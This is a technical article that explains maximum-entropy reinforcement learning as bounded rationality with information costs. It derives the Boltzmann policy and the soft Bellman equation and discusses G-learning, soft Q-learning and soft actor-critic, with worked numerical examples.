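# Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning as bounded rationality with information costs

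## Decision processes, entropy and the cost of departing from a default

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for randomness, which grows as the agent spreads its choices more evenly over the available actions. The agent's best strategy is therefore random to some degree, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner that fully observes its situation can always do as well as possible with one fixed action for each situation.

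The same formulas follow from a theory of bounded rationality, the study of agents that lack the resources to find the best option, which began with the economist Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope that a predator would eat before it had considered every escape path. In the version of the theory relevant here, the agent has a default way of acting and incurs a penalty for every departure from it. If the default is to choose uniformly at random, this penalty is almost equivalent to a bonus for randomness.

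### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of a task in which present choices affect later ones. It consists of states s, actions a, a reward r(s, a), and transition probabilities P(s′|s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now.

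The state value V(s) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from state s onward if it follows π. The action value Q(s, a) is the corresponding total if the agent first takes action a and follows π from then on. Each determines the other:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′), summed over next states s′

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a), summed over actions a

These two relations are the Bellman equation for the policy π. For the best policy, a maximum replaces the average in the second line, so V(s) is the largest Q(s, a).

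A machine is either working or broken. The operator can run a working machine hard, for a reward of 1 and a 50% chance of breaking it, or gently, for a reward of 0.8 and no chance of breaking it. A broken machine needs one step of repair, which gives no reward. With γ = 0.9, an operator who always runs the machine gently can expect a discounted total of 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8 from a working machine and 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 from a broken one. Running a working machine hard once and gently from then on gives an expected total of 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 7.2) = 7.84. Gentle running has the higher Q, so it is the best policy, although hard running gives a larger immediate reward. An operator who tosses a coin to choose between the two whenever the machine is working can expect about 7.35 from a working machine.

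The two action values differ by only 0.16. The classical solution puts probability 1 on gentle running, and would do so even if the gap were 0.001. An agent with an entropy bonus, or with a cost for departing from its default, chooses gentle running with a probability that depends on the size of the gap.

### Entropy and relative entropy

The Shannon entropy of a policy in a given state measures how spread out its choices are:

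H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Entropy is 0 when one action has probability 1. It reaches its maximum, log n, when all n actions are equally likely. This maximum is 0.693 nats for two actions and 1.099 nats for three.

Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the policy with a second distribution ρ:

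KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a))

Here ρ is the default policy, the distribution over actions that the agent can follow without penalty. The divergence is zero when π equals ρ and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if π ever takes an action that has zero probability under ρ. It is also asymmetric. If the default is a fair coin and the policy is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.368 nats, but swapping the two coins raises it to 0.511 nats.

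When ρ is uniform over n actions, the definition simplifies to KL(π‖ρ) = log n − H(π). A penalty of τ per nat of departure from ρ is therefore equivalent to a bonus of τ per nat of entropy, minus the constant τ log n. This constant doesn't affect which policy is best in a single choice.

### The one-shot problem and its solution

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, build the theory up from a single decision. The agent faces actions with known utilities U(a), starts from a default ρ, and picks the policy π that maximizes

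F(π) = Σ π(a) U(a) − τ KL(π‖ρ)

The first term is expected utility and the second is the information cost. Their difference F is the free energy, a name that comes from thermodynamics. The temperature τ is the price, in units of utility, of one nat of departure from the default. (Much of the literature writes 1/β or 1/α for it, so that a high β means a capable agent.)

Finding the maximum takes a few lines. The probabilities must sum to 1, so attach a Lagrange multiplier λ to that condition and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

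U(a) − τ log(π(a)/ρ(a)) − τ − λ = 0

Solving for π(a) gives ρ(a) exp(U(a)/τ) times a factor that is the same for every action. The sum condition fixes that factor, and the result is the Boltzmann policy:

π(a) = ρ(a) exp(U(a)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ ρ(a) exp(U(a)/τ)

There is only one such maximum. As the derivation in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) points out, relative entropy is strictly convex in π, so the free energy is strictly concave and cannot have two separate peaks. To get the value of the maximum, note that log(π(a)/ρ(a)) equals U(a)/τ − log Z under the Boltzmann policy. Put this into F, and the expected utilities cancel, which leaves

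F = τ log Z = τ log Σ ρ(a) exp(U(a)/τ)

This is the optimal free energy, the worth of the whole decision problem to an agent that has to pay for deliberating.

Under the Boltzmann policy π, the ratio of two action probabilities is their ratio under the default ρ times exp of the utility gap divided by τ, so only differences in utility matter. Any other policy π′ falls short of the optimum by exactly τ KL(π′‖π). An action with higher utility has a higher probability relative to the default and therefore a larger penalty, which makes U(a) − τ log(π(a)/ρ(a)) the same for every action. Ortega (2026) calls this an indifference condition in *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization*.

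A penalty on information cost can also be replaced by a limit on it. In *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, Gottwald and Braun (2019) start from an agent that maximizes expected utility subject to an upper limit on its information cost. The Lagrange multiplier on that limit plays the role of τ, so a tight limit corresponds to a high temperature.

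### An example with three actions

Let the utilities be 1, 0.5 and 0, the default uniform, and τ = 0.5. The factors exp(U/τ) are then 7.389, 2.718 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives a policy of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Expected utility is 0.665 × 1 + 0.245 × 0.5 = 0.788. The policy has an entropy of 0.832 nats, so its KL divergence from the default is 1.099 − 0.832 = 0.266 nats (calculated from unrounded values). Multiplying this by τ gives an information cost of 0.133. Subtracting that cost from expected utility gives a free energy of 0.6545, which equals τ log Z.

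The alternatives do worse. An agent that stays with the default has no information cost and gets 0.5. An agent that always takes the best action gets a utility of 1, but it departs from the default by the full 1.099 nats, and subtracting the information cost of 0.549 leaves 0.451. Always taking the best action is therefore worse than not deliberating at all at this temperature, and becomes better only when τ drops below about 0.455.

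| Temperature τ | Policy | Expected utility | Cost in nats | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| → 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.099 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.000 | 0.997 | 1.058 | 0.891 |
| 0.5 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.788 | 0.266 | 0.6545 |
| 2 | 0.419, 0.326, 0.254 | 0.582 | 0.021 | 0.541 |
| → ∞ | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first and last rows hold in general. As τ goes to zero, the penalty for departing from the default vanishes, the policy converges on the action with the highest utility, and the free energy approaches that utility. This is the perfectly rational agent of classical decision theory. If several actions tie for best, the agent chooses among them in proportion to their default probabilities. Ortega and colleagues describe this limit as a uniform choice among the tied actions, which is right when the default gives them equal probability. As τ grows without bound,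 the policy returns to the default, and the free energy approaches the default's expected utility.

The default matters at every temperature in between. With the same utilities and τ = 0.5, but a default of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, as for an agent with a habit of taking the worst action, the policy becomes 0.564, 0.207 and 0.229. The worthless third action now gets more probability than the second because the objective penalizes departures from the default.

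### Why charge for relative entropy?

Relative entropy can be justified as a cost of deliberation by treating a decision as a narrowing of options. An agent that starts with eight equally likely options and ends with one has halved the field three times, and the relative entropy is log 8, or three bits. More generally, an agent that confines itself to a set of actions with total default probability p has moved −log p from its default. Ortega and Braun offer a physical analogy in their 2012 paper. Pushing a gas molecule into a fraction p of its box at constant temperature takes work proportional to −log p, and any real decision-maker is also a physical system. They also derive the logarithm from axioms. If the cost of reaching a narrower state depends only on its probability, rises as that probability falls, and adds up over successive steps, then it must be a constant times −log p. A search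 through random candidates gives the same form if the cost is the logarithm of the expected number of draws. Gottwald and Braun derive relative entropy itself from additivity. It is the only possible measure if choosing a group of options and then a member of the group costs as much in total as choosing the member directly.

These arguments depend heavily on additivity, and a different assumption gives a different cost. Ortega treats relative entropy as one of a larger family, the f-divergences, each of which produces its own pattern of random choice on the same task. Gottwald and Braun prove that within this family a decision made in one step never costs less than the same decision made in stages. They suggest that relative entropy may be the part of the cost that no better procedure can remove. In 2015, Ortega and colleagues described the exact relationship between relative entropy and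 the time and memory used by an actual computation as unknown.

An old objection to theories of this kind is that an agent that maximizes utility minus the cost of thinking has a new optimization problem, usually harder than the first, and solving that problem has its own cost, which leads to an infinite regress. Ortega and colleagues answer that the agent never solves the second problem. It tries to maximize plain utility, runs out of resources at a moment it could not foresee, and acts on what it has. In their account, the free energy, with its trade-off between utility and cost, is how an outside observer would describe the resulting behaviour. The agent can also follow the Boltzmann policy without calculating Z, by drawing candidates from its default and accepting or rejecting each one with a probability that depends on the candidate's utility.

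### Two lines of work

The Boltzmann formula is older than either field. Psychologists and economists had used rules of this type since Luce's work on stochastic choice in 1959, and in 1974 McFadden showed that the formula also describes people who maximize a utility containing a certain kind of random noise. In 1995 McKelvey and Palfrey built a theory of games with such players, and Ortega and Braun class that theory as the uniform-default case of their own model. In control engineering, Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2006) studied problems that penalize the controller for pushing a system away from what it would do if left alone, with the penalty measured by relative entropy. The mathematics is nearly the same as for the bounded agent, but the randomness comes from the system's own dynamics rather than, as in the theory of bounded rationality, from the agent's limits.

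In *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010), Ortega and Braun drew on this work to propose expected utility minus the cost of leaving an initial distribution as a general account of limited agents. In reinforcement learning, the formula was a popular rule for picking actions, known as "softmax". The entropy bonus later became the basis of soft Q-learning (2017) and soft actor-critic (2018), whose designers justified it mainly by exploration and robustness and said little about scarce resources. Researchers in the two fields now borrow openly from each other. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, trains an agent with a default that adapts to its own average behaviour, and presents the penalty for leaving that default as a model of an internal resource limit.

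## Soft value iteration and soft Q-learning

In a Markov decision process, the agent chooses an action in every state it reaches. An agent with limited resources incurs the information cost with each choice, and it discounts later costs at the same rate as later rewards.

### The entropy bonus and the information cost

With a uniform default over |A| actions, the relative entropy is log|A| − H(π), because log(π(a)|A|) splits into log|A| + log π(a). Multiplying by τ and rearranging gives the identity that links the two fields:

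τH(π) = τ log|A| − τ KL(π‖uniform)

At each step, then, an agent with an entropy bonus receives what an agent with an information cost receives, plus τ log|A|. Over an endless run, the extra amounts add up to τ log|A| × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = τ log|A|/(1 − γ). If every state offers the same actions and the task never ends, no policy can change that total, so the two objectives rank all policies in the same order and share an optimal policy. *Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration* (Cohen, Yu et al., 2019) describes the objectives as equal "up to a constant". The constant matters when the agent's choices affect how many actions it will have later or how long the task lasts.

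### The soft Bellman equation

Let F(s) be the best total of discounted reward minus information cost that the agent can expect from state s. If the agent already knew F for every state it might reach next, each action in s would have a definite worth:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) F(s′)

Choosing an action in s is now a one-shot problem with Q(s, a) as the utilities. The solution is the Boltzmann policy, with probabilities proportional to ρ(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/τ), and the worth of the choice is the optimal free energy:

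F(s) = τ log Σ ρ(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

The equations for Q and F together form the soft Bellman equation. It differs from the ordinary Bellman equation only in replacing the maximum over actions with this smoother function, which becomes the maximum as τ goes to zero. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) derives the equation this way, from an agent that can depart only a limited amount from its default at each step. With the entropy bonus, the sum does not include the factor ρ(a|s).

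Outcomes that depend on chance are still averaged in the ordinary way, inside the exponential, because the information penalty applies only to changes in the agent's own choices, and the agent can't change the transition probabilities. Applying the log-and-exponential formula to chance as well would overvalue gambles. With τ = 1, a fair coin toss with a reward of 1 or 0 would be valued at log((e + 1)/2) = 0.62 instead of 0.5. Grau-Moya and colleagues deliberately do something similar, with a separate parameter, for an agent that is unsure of the transition probabilities. A positive value makes the agent optimistic about them, and a negative value makes it pessimistic.

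The example of the machine that its operator can run hard or gently shows the effect of looking ahead. With a uniform default and τ = 0.1, the soft Bellman equation gives a working machine a value of 7.53, compared with 8 for a perfectly rational operator. Under the soft policy, the operator runs the machine gently 80% of the time.

The older softmax rule, also called Boltzmann exploration, puts the ordinary action values into the same formula. The gap between those values is 0.16, which would give gentle running a probability of 83%. The bounded operator is a little less careful because it accounts for its own future mistakes and information costs. These make a working machine worth less to it, so it loses less by breaking one, and the gap shrinks to 0.139.

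### Solving the equation by iteration

F appears on both sides of the soft Bellman equation, so the usual method is soft value iteration, which starts from a guess, computes the right-hand side for every state, and uses the result as the next guess. This works because the update is a contraction, meaning it brings any two guesses closer together.

Let F₁ and F₂ be two guesses that differ by at most ε in any state. Their action values differ by at most γε, because Q weights the next state's value by γ and averaging over next states can't enlarge a difference. Raising every Q by γε multiplies every term exp(Q/τ) by exp(γε/τ). This factor comes out of the sum, and τ times its logarithm is γε, so the updated guesses differ by at most γε.

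Each sweep thus multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the equation has exactly one solution and the iteration converges to it from any starting point. With γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps cut the error to below 1% of its initial size. This guarantee is the same as for ordinary value iteration and does not depend on the temperature.

### How much plain reward the agent loses

The policy that solves the soft equation is optimal for reward minus information cost. Its plain reward is usually below the maximum, and this shortfall is called the regularization bias. With a uniform default policy, the bias is at most τ log|A|/(1 − γ).

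To prove this, write V* for the highest plain value of a state and V_soft for the plain value of the soft-optimal policy. The relative entropy from a uniform default always lies between 0 and log|A|. Consider first the policy that earns V*. Its information cost is at most τ log|A| per step, so its plain value minus its costs is at least V* − τ log|A|/(1 − γ). The soft-optimal policy does at least as well on that measure, which gives

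V* − τ log|A|/(1 − γ) ≤ F ≤ V_soft ≤ V*

The middle inequality holds because information costs are never negative. V_soft therefore lies within τ log|A|/(1 − γ) of V*.

A minimal example has one state and two actions, with rewards 1 and 0. Let γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, with a uniform default. Both actions lead back to the same state, so their Q values differ by 1, and the agent takes the better one with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.731. It earns 0.731 per step, or 7.31 in total, while always taking the better action would earn 10. The policy diverges from the default by 0.111 nats per step, for a total information cost of 1.11, which leaves an information-cost value of 6.20. The entropy-bonus value of the same policy is 13.13, which is higher by log 2/(1 − 0.9) = 6.93, consistent with the identity.

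| Temperature τ | Probability of better action | Information-cost value | Entropy-bonus value | Plain reward | Bias | Bound on bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 9.31 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0.0005 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 7.17 | 10.63 | 8.81 | 1.19 | 3.47 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 6.20 | 13.13 | 7.31 | 2.69 | 6.93 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 5.62 | 19.48 | 6.22 | 3.78 | 13.86 |

The entropy-bonus value is higher than the reward any policy could obtain, and the information-cost value is lower than the reward the agent obtains, so neither soft value is a forecast of reward.

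The bound is loose here because it has to hold for every possible set of rewards. When τ is small compared with the gap between the actions, the true bias falls exponentially as τ decreases, while the bound falls only in proportion to τ. With two actions, the loss per step never exceeds about 0.28τ, whatever the gap, while the bound is 0.69τ. The loss can reach a larger fraction of the bound when there are many bad actions, because together they can receive a lot of probability even if each is unlikely. With one good action and 1,000 equally bad ones, the loss can reach 4.4τ per step, against a bound of 6.9τ.

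### Linearly solvable control

Before these algorithms, Todorov's *Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2006) identified a class of problems in which the equation is much easier to solve. The controller chooses the probabilities of the next state directly, rather than choosing among actions, and its default is the system's undisturbed behaviour, the "passive dynamics" p(s′|s). In Todorov's 2014 lecture slides, the cost at each step is the current state's cost plus the relative entropy between the controlled and passive probabilities. The controller can't produce a transition that is impossible under the passive dynamics.

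In terms of rewards, with no discounting, the value of a state is

V(s) = r(s) + τ log Σ p(s′|s) exp(V(s′)/τ)

Now define z(s) = exp(V(s)/τ), which Todorov calls the desirability of the state. Dividing the equation by τ and taking exponentials gives

z(s) = exp(r(s)/τ) Σ p(s′|s) z(s′)

Without the logarithm, the equation is linear in z, so standard linear algebra can solve it. The optimal controlled transition probabilities are proportional to p(s′|s) z(s′).

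In a short corridor, room A is next to the exit and room B is behind A. An uncontrolled walker in A moves to the exit or to B with equal probability, and one in B moves to A or stays put with equal probability. Each step has a reward of −1, τ is 1, and the exit has z = 1. The two linear equations give z(A) = 0.192 and z(B) = 0.043, and taking logarithms gives values of −1.65 and −3.14. The controlled walker goes from A to the exit with probability 0.96 and from B to A with probability 0.82. An uncontrolled walker needs an average of 4 steps to exit from A and 6 from B, while a walker with no penalty for changing the move probabilities would need 1 and 2.

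Todorov reports that this approach can approximate shortest-path problems to any precision, and that it can approximate ordinary decision processes by embedding them in his class of problems. The linear equation also leads to a learning rule, Z-learning, which estimates z from observed transitions without action values. In his tests, it outperformed Q-learning, the standard method for learning action values by trial and error.

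The equation is linear only under certain restrictions. The reward must not depend on the action, and discounting makes the equation nonlinear again, as Gispen and Lamacraft (2020) point out in *Ground States of Quantum Many Body Lattice Models via Reinforcement Learning*. When running the machine hard, the controller could also reduce the chance of a breakdown from 50% to 10% for a penalty of 0.368 nats, which the machine's operator cannot do. This is reasonable when control means pushing a system around, but not when the agent must accept whatever outcome its action produces.

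In a maze, each action leads to one known square, so choosing an action is the same as choosing the next state. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (2021) starts from this case and uses a default policy as the passive dynamics. *Entropy regularized reinforcement learning using large deviation theory* (Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2023) extends linear solutions to a broader class of long-running tasks, in which rewards may depend on actions. Its main result still assumes that the agent can alter the transition probabilities as well as its policy. If transitions are deterministic, there is nothing to alter, so the solution also applies to an agent that controls only its policy.

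### G-learning

Q-learning adjusts a table of action values after each observed step, so it does not need the transition probabilities that value iteration requires. When action a in state s brings reward r and leads to s′, the agent moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′.

Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, argue that the maximum causes trouble early in learning, when the entries are noisy. The largest of several noisy estimates tends to be one that chance has pushed up. Economists call this the winner's curse, after the bidder who wins an auction by overestimating the prize. If two actions are both worth 0 and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1, the larger estimate averages 0.56. With ten such actions, the largest averages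 1.54. Each update passes the error on to earlier states, and the agent later has to unlearn it.

Noise in the value estimates does little harm when one action is much better than another, because the agent still ranks them correctly, or when the two are nearly equal, because a wrong choice loses little reward. According to Fox and colleagues, the harm occurs between these cases, when the gap is about as large as the noise. However, even a clearly inferior action can look good if it leads to a region where every state's value is overestimated. Exploration can correct some of this error, because an agent that follows its estimates visits the overestimated states and learns that their values are lower.

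Their algorithm, G-learning, replaces the maximum in the update with the soft value, so the target becomes

r + γτ log Σ ρ(a′|s′) exp(Q(s′, a′)/τ)

In the example of two worthless actions, setting τ = 1 reduces the average overestimate from 0.56 to about 0.21. With τ fixed, the table converges to the solution of the soft Bellman equation if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. To approach the ordinary optimum, the agent has to lower τ as it learns.

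Fox and colleagues also argue that a suitable temperature always exists, assuming the current estimates are right on average. At a very high temperature, the target uses the default's average over actions, which is too low if some actions are better than others. At zero temperature, it uses the maximum, which is too high. The target changes continuously between these extremes, so at some temperature it must be right on average. The argument doesn't give a way to find this temperature, which may differ from state to state. It also relies on the information-cost form of the soft value. With an entropy bonus, the soft value is never below the maximum, because it includes the constant τ log|A|.

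In practice they let 1/τ grow in proportion to the number of steps. They tested this on an 8 × 8 grid with walls, where the agent could move in eight directions or stay put and sometimes slid to a neighbouring square. In one version each step cost exactly 1. In another the cost varied randomly around 1 with a standard deviation of 2, and in a third the average cost differed between actions and the standard deviation was 4. The default policy was uniform. Over 250,000 updates, averaged across 100 runs, G-learning had the lowest bias, the lowest error and the best policy in both versions with random costs. The other methods included Q-learning and Double Q-learning, which uses two separate estimates to counter the same bias.

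A method that learned the value of the uniform default policy also beat Q-learning at first, before falling behind, which supports the explanation that Q-learning commits too early. The comparison somewhat favours G-learning, because Fox and colleagues tuned its cooling rate for each task using five preliminary runs. The tables are also tiny by later standards. In larger systems, softening hasn't removed the need for other corrections. *Soft Q Network* (Liu, Liu and Gu, 2020), a preprint that applies soft values to neural networks, still uses a pair of networks to counter overestimation.

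Fox and colleagues also compared Q-learning and G-learning on a grid with a cliff along one edge, where a step cost 1, a fall cost 5, and the agent took a random action 10% of the time. Q-learning learned the short path along the edge and kept falling off. G-learning stayed farther from the edge, because an agent near the cliff has to rule out the downward move, which has a high information cost under a uniform default, while random moves farther away do little harm. At the cooling rate they report for this task, however, τ would still be 4 after 250,000 steps, so the cautious agent's values still included a large information cost.

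### Soft Q-learning for continuous actions

A robot that sets the torque of its joints has infinitely many actions, so no table can list them and the sum in the soft value becomes an integral. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, developed soft Q-learning for this setting. They used the entropy bonus, for which the soft value is

V(s) = τ log ∫ exp(Q(s, a)/τ) da

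If each of the d action dimensions runs from −1 to 1, this again differs from the information-cost version with a uniform default by a constant, now τd log 2 per step. The bias bound doesn't carry over, because a policy that always takes one exact action has infinite relative entropy with respect to a uniform density. Any bound on the bias therefore requires an assumption about how sharply Q falls away from its peak.

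The algorithm stores past transitions and trains a neural network to predict Q. For each stored transition, it computes the target r + γV(s′) from a delayed copy of the network, which keeps the target from shifting at every update. To estimate the integral in V, it draws actions from a distribution q and averages exp(Q/τ)/q over them. The estimate of V is then τ times the logarithm of this average. Dividing by q corrects for drawing some actions more often than others. A uniform q is simple, but when the action space has many dimensions, most samples land where exp(Q/τ) is negligible. The ideal q is the Boltzmann policy, for which the ratio is the same at every action, so a single sample would give the exact integral.

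The agent also needs samples from the Boltzmann policy in order to act, and Q may have several peaks of irregular shape. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore train a second network, the sampler, which takes the state and some random noise and outputs an action. Their training method, Stein variational gradient descent, draws a batch of actions aᵢ and works out how each output a should move to bring the batch closer to the Boltzmann policy:

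Δa = average over i of [κ(aᵢ, a) ∇Q(s, aᵢ) + τ ∇κ(aᵢ, a)]

Here κ measures how close two actions are and is largest when they coincide, and both gradients are with respect to aᵢ. The ∇Q term moves the action toward higher Q, using the slopes at nearby samples. The ∇κ term pushes it away from its neighbours, with a force proportional to τ. Training then adjusts the sampler's weights so that the same noise produces the shifted action next time. Without the repulsion, the samples would collect at the peaks of Q, and the method would closely resemble deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an earlier algorithm that learns a single action for each state.

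Using the sampler as q is difficult in practice because the estimate of V requires the probability density of each action. The density depends on how much the network stretches or compresses the noise around that point, which is given by the determinant of the network's Jacobian matrix. Early in training this determinant is usually zero, and the formula breaks down. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore begin with uniform samples and switch to the sampler later.

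In a simple test with four equally good goals around a starting point, the policy trained with soft Q-learning went to all four, while DDPG settled on one. Two harder tasks each contained a trap. In the first, a simulated snake earned reward for speed in either direction and a large bonus for crossing a finish line on one side. Every soft Q-learning run found the bonus, compared with 80% of the DDPG runs. In the second, a four-legged robot in a maze had to choose between two passages that looked the same at first, one of which was blocked. Every soft Q-learning run found the open passage, compared with 60% of the DDPG runs.

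Haarnoja and colleagues designed these tasks so that keeping several options open would help, and they compared soft Q-learning only with DDPG. The published curves show the best distance reached at any time in training, which measures discovery better than the quality of the final policy. They also added random noise to both algorithms' actions, so the soft policy's own randomness was not the only source of exploration.

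## Soft policy iteration, soft actor-critic and policy gradients with entropy

Soft Q-learning directly learns the action values of the best soft policy. For continuous actions, it needs a second network to draw samples from that policy. Soft actor-critic instead keeps an explicit policy with a simple form. It approximates soft policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it.

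### Soft policy iteration

Let F_π(s) be the discounted total of reward minus information cost that a policy π obtains from state s onward, whether or not π is the best policy. It satisfies two equations:

Q_π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) F_π(s′)

F_π(s) = Σ π(a|s) [Q_π(s, a) − τ log(π(a|s)/ρ(a|s))]

The evaluation step solves these equations by iteration. Because π is fixed during this step, its information cost in each state is constant, so the step is ordinary policy evaluation with that cost subtracted from the reward. It has the same convergence guarantee as soft value iteration.

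The improvement step treats each state as a one-shot problem with utilities Q_π(s, a). The best answer is the Boltzmann policy B(a|s) of these values. An agent that can represent only some policies, such as Gaussian ones, chooses the policy π′ among them with the smallest KL(π′‖B), a step called projection.

The new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state. To prove this, recall that π′ falls short of the highest free energy in a state by exactly τ KL(π′‖B), so the smallest divergence gives the highest free energy. The old policy is also in the repertoire, which means that

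F_π(s) ≤ Σ π′(a|s) [Q_π(s, a) − τ log(π′(a|s)/ρ(a|s))]

The right-hand side is the value of following π′ for one step and π afterwards. Applying the same inequality to the next state shows that following π′ for two steps is at least as good as following it for one. After k steps, the old policy's contribution is weighted by γᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows. In the limit the agent follows π′ at every step, so F_π(s) ≤ F_π′(s). If the improvement step can no longer raise the free energy in any state, the same argument with the inequality reversed shows that no policy in the repertoire does better.

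The machine that its operator can run hard or gently illustrates soft policy iteration, with a uniform default and τ = 0.1. If the operator chooses by tossing a coin, there is no information cost, and a working machine is worth 7.35. Under the coin-toss values, running the machine gently is worth 0.131 more than running it hard, so the improved policy runs it gently 78.7% of the time. That policy has a soft value of 7.529. All later rounds together add less than 0.001, and the probability of running the machine gently settles at 80%.

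Evaluation thus computes the free energy of the current policy, and improvement maximizes free energy one state at a time. With a uniform default policy, this procedure differs only by a constant τ log|A| per step from the one Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues published in 2018 with soft actor-critic. The proof requires exact action values and a policy that can be changed in each state separately. A neural network meets neither condition, because its values are approximate and changing the policy in one state also changes it in others.

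### Soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic trains one network, the critic, to predict Q and another, the actor, to produce the policy. It alternates small gradient updates of the two networks rather than running each step of soft policy iteration to completion.

The critic learns from observed transitions. For a transition from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm draws a next action a′ from the current policy and moves Q(s, a) towards

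r + γ [Q(s′, a′) − τ log π(a′|s′)]

The bracket estimates the soft value of s′, including the entropy bonus, from a single action. The actor's loss is the average of τ log π(a|s) − Q(s, a) over actions drawn from the policy. Luo, Zhao and colleagues show in *Drift, Then Spread* (2026) that this average equals τ KL(π‖B) − τ log Z. Log Z doesn't depend on the policy, so lowering the loss brings the policy closer to the Boltzmann policy B and doesn't require calculating Z.

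Both losses follow from the theory, which also permits the use of a replay buffer, a store of past transitions, typically the last million. The reward and next state in a stored transition don't depend on which policy chose the action, and the update draws a′ afresh from the current policy, so old data can be used to evaluate a new policy. The buffer's contents do determine in which states the critic becomes accurate, and the theory gives no guidance on this.

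The twin critics are an engineering device. The algorithm trains two critics from different starting weights and uses the lower prediction. This offsets the winner's curse, which arises because the actor moves towards actions whose values the critic overestimates. The delayed copies of the critics that supply Q(s′, a′) are also an engineering device, and soft Q-learning uses them too. They usually move 0.5% of the way towards the current critics at each update.

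The policy's shape is a matter of convenience too. For each action dimension, the actor outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, draws standard normal noise ε, and computes

a = tanh(μ + σε)

The tanh function squashes the action into the range from −1 to 1. Squashing changes the density, so the algorithm subtracts log(1 − a²) for each dimension from the Gaussian log-density. Because the action is a smooth function of the noise, the algorithm can use the slope of Q with respect to the action to adjust the actor's weights. Bounded actions also matter for the bounded-rationality reading, because an unlimited range has no uniform distribution to serve as the default.

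A Gaussian can be far from the Boltzmann policy when several different actions are good. Suppose the Boltzmann policy has k equal and well-separated peaks. A policy that matches one peak is k times as dense there, so its divergence from the Boltzmann policy is log k, or 0.69 nats for two peaks and 1.39 for four. The agent loses τ log k in free energy but no plain reward. A Gaussian wide enough to cover all the peaks would also choose the bad actions between them, which usually loses more free energy, so the actor tends to settle on one peak.

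### Temperature tuning as a budget

With a fixed τ, the agent pays a fixed price per nat, and the number of nats it spends depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving τ. Later versions of soft actor-critic therefore fix the amount of entropy and let the price adjust. They choose a target entropy H₀ and change τ by gradient descent on the loss

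τ (H(π) − H₀)

τ falls when the policy is more random than the target, giving rewards more weight, and rises when the policy is less random. This makes τ the Lagrange multiplier on a constraint that the average entropy must be at least H₀. With a uniform default policy, this constraint is an upper limit on information cost.

The usual target is minus one nat per action dimension. A continuous distribution can have negative entropy, because its density can exceed 1. A uniform density on the range from −1 to 1 is ½ everywhere, so its entropy is −log ½ = ln 2 = 0.693 nats. The relative entropy between the policy and this default is the default's entropy minus the policy's:

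ln 2 − (−1) = 0.693 + 1 = 1.693 nats per dimension

A budget of 1.693 nats per action dimension equals 2.44 bits. A policy that chooses uniformly from a fraction e^−1.693 = 0.184 of the range uses exactly this budget. A robot with six joint torques has a total budget of 10.2 nats per decision. *Mean Flow Policy Optimization* (Dong, Zhang and Cheng, 2026) uses a target entropy of −0.5 per dimension, which gives a budget of 1.193 nats and corresponds to a uniform choice over 30% of the range.

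The limit on information applies to the average over states, and all states share one temperature. The agent can therefore use many nats where precision brings a lot of reward and few where it hardly matters. The temperature rises as rewards grow during training. Dong and colleagues give this as a reason to tune it automatically, because an agent with a fixed temperature may explore too little once its rewards have grown.

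The target of minus one is not derived from any limit on the agent, and its meaning depends on units. If the same algorithm measured entropy over a range from −2 to 2, the uniform default would have an entropy of ln 4, and the same target would allow 2.39 nats per dimension.

### Entropy in the value function or only in the gradient

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly by making actions that turned out better than expected more likely. The update for a sampled action is ∇log π(a|s) times its advantage, the amount by which its value exceeds the average for that state. Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C, 2016) and proximal policy optimization (PPO, 2017) commonly add τ times the gradient of the policy's entropy in the states the agent visits. They compute the advantages from rewards without an entropy term.

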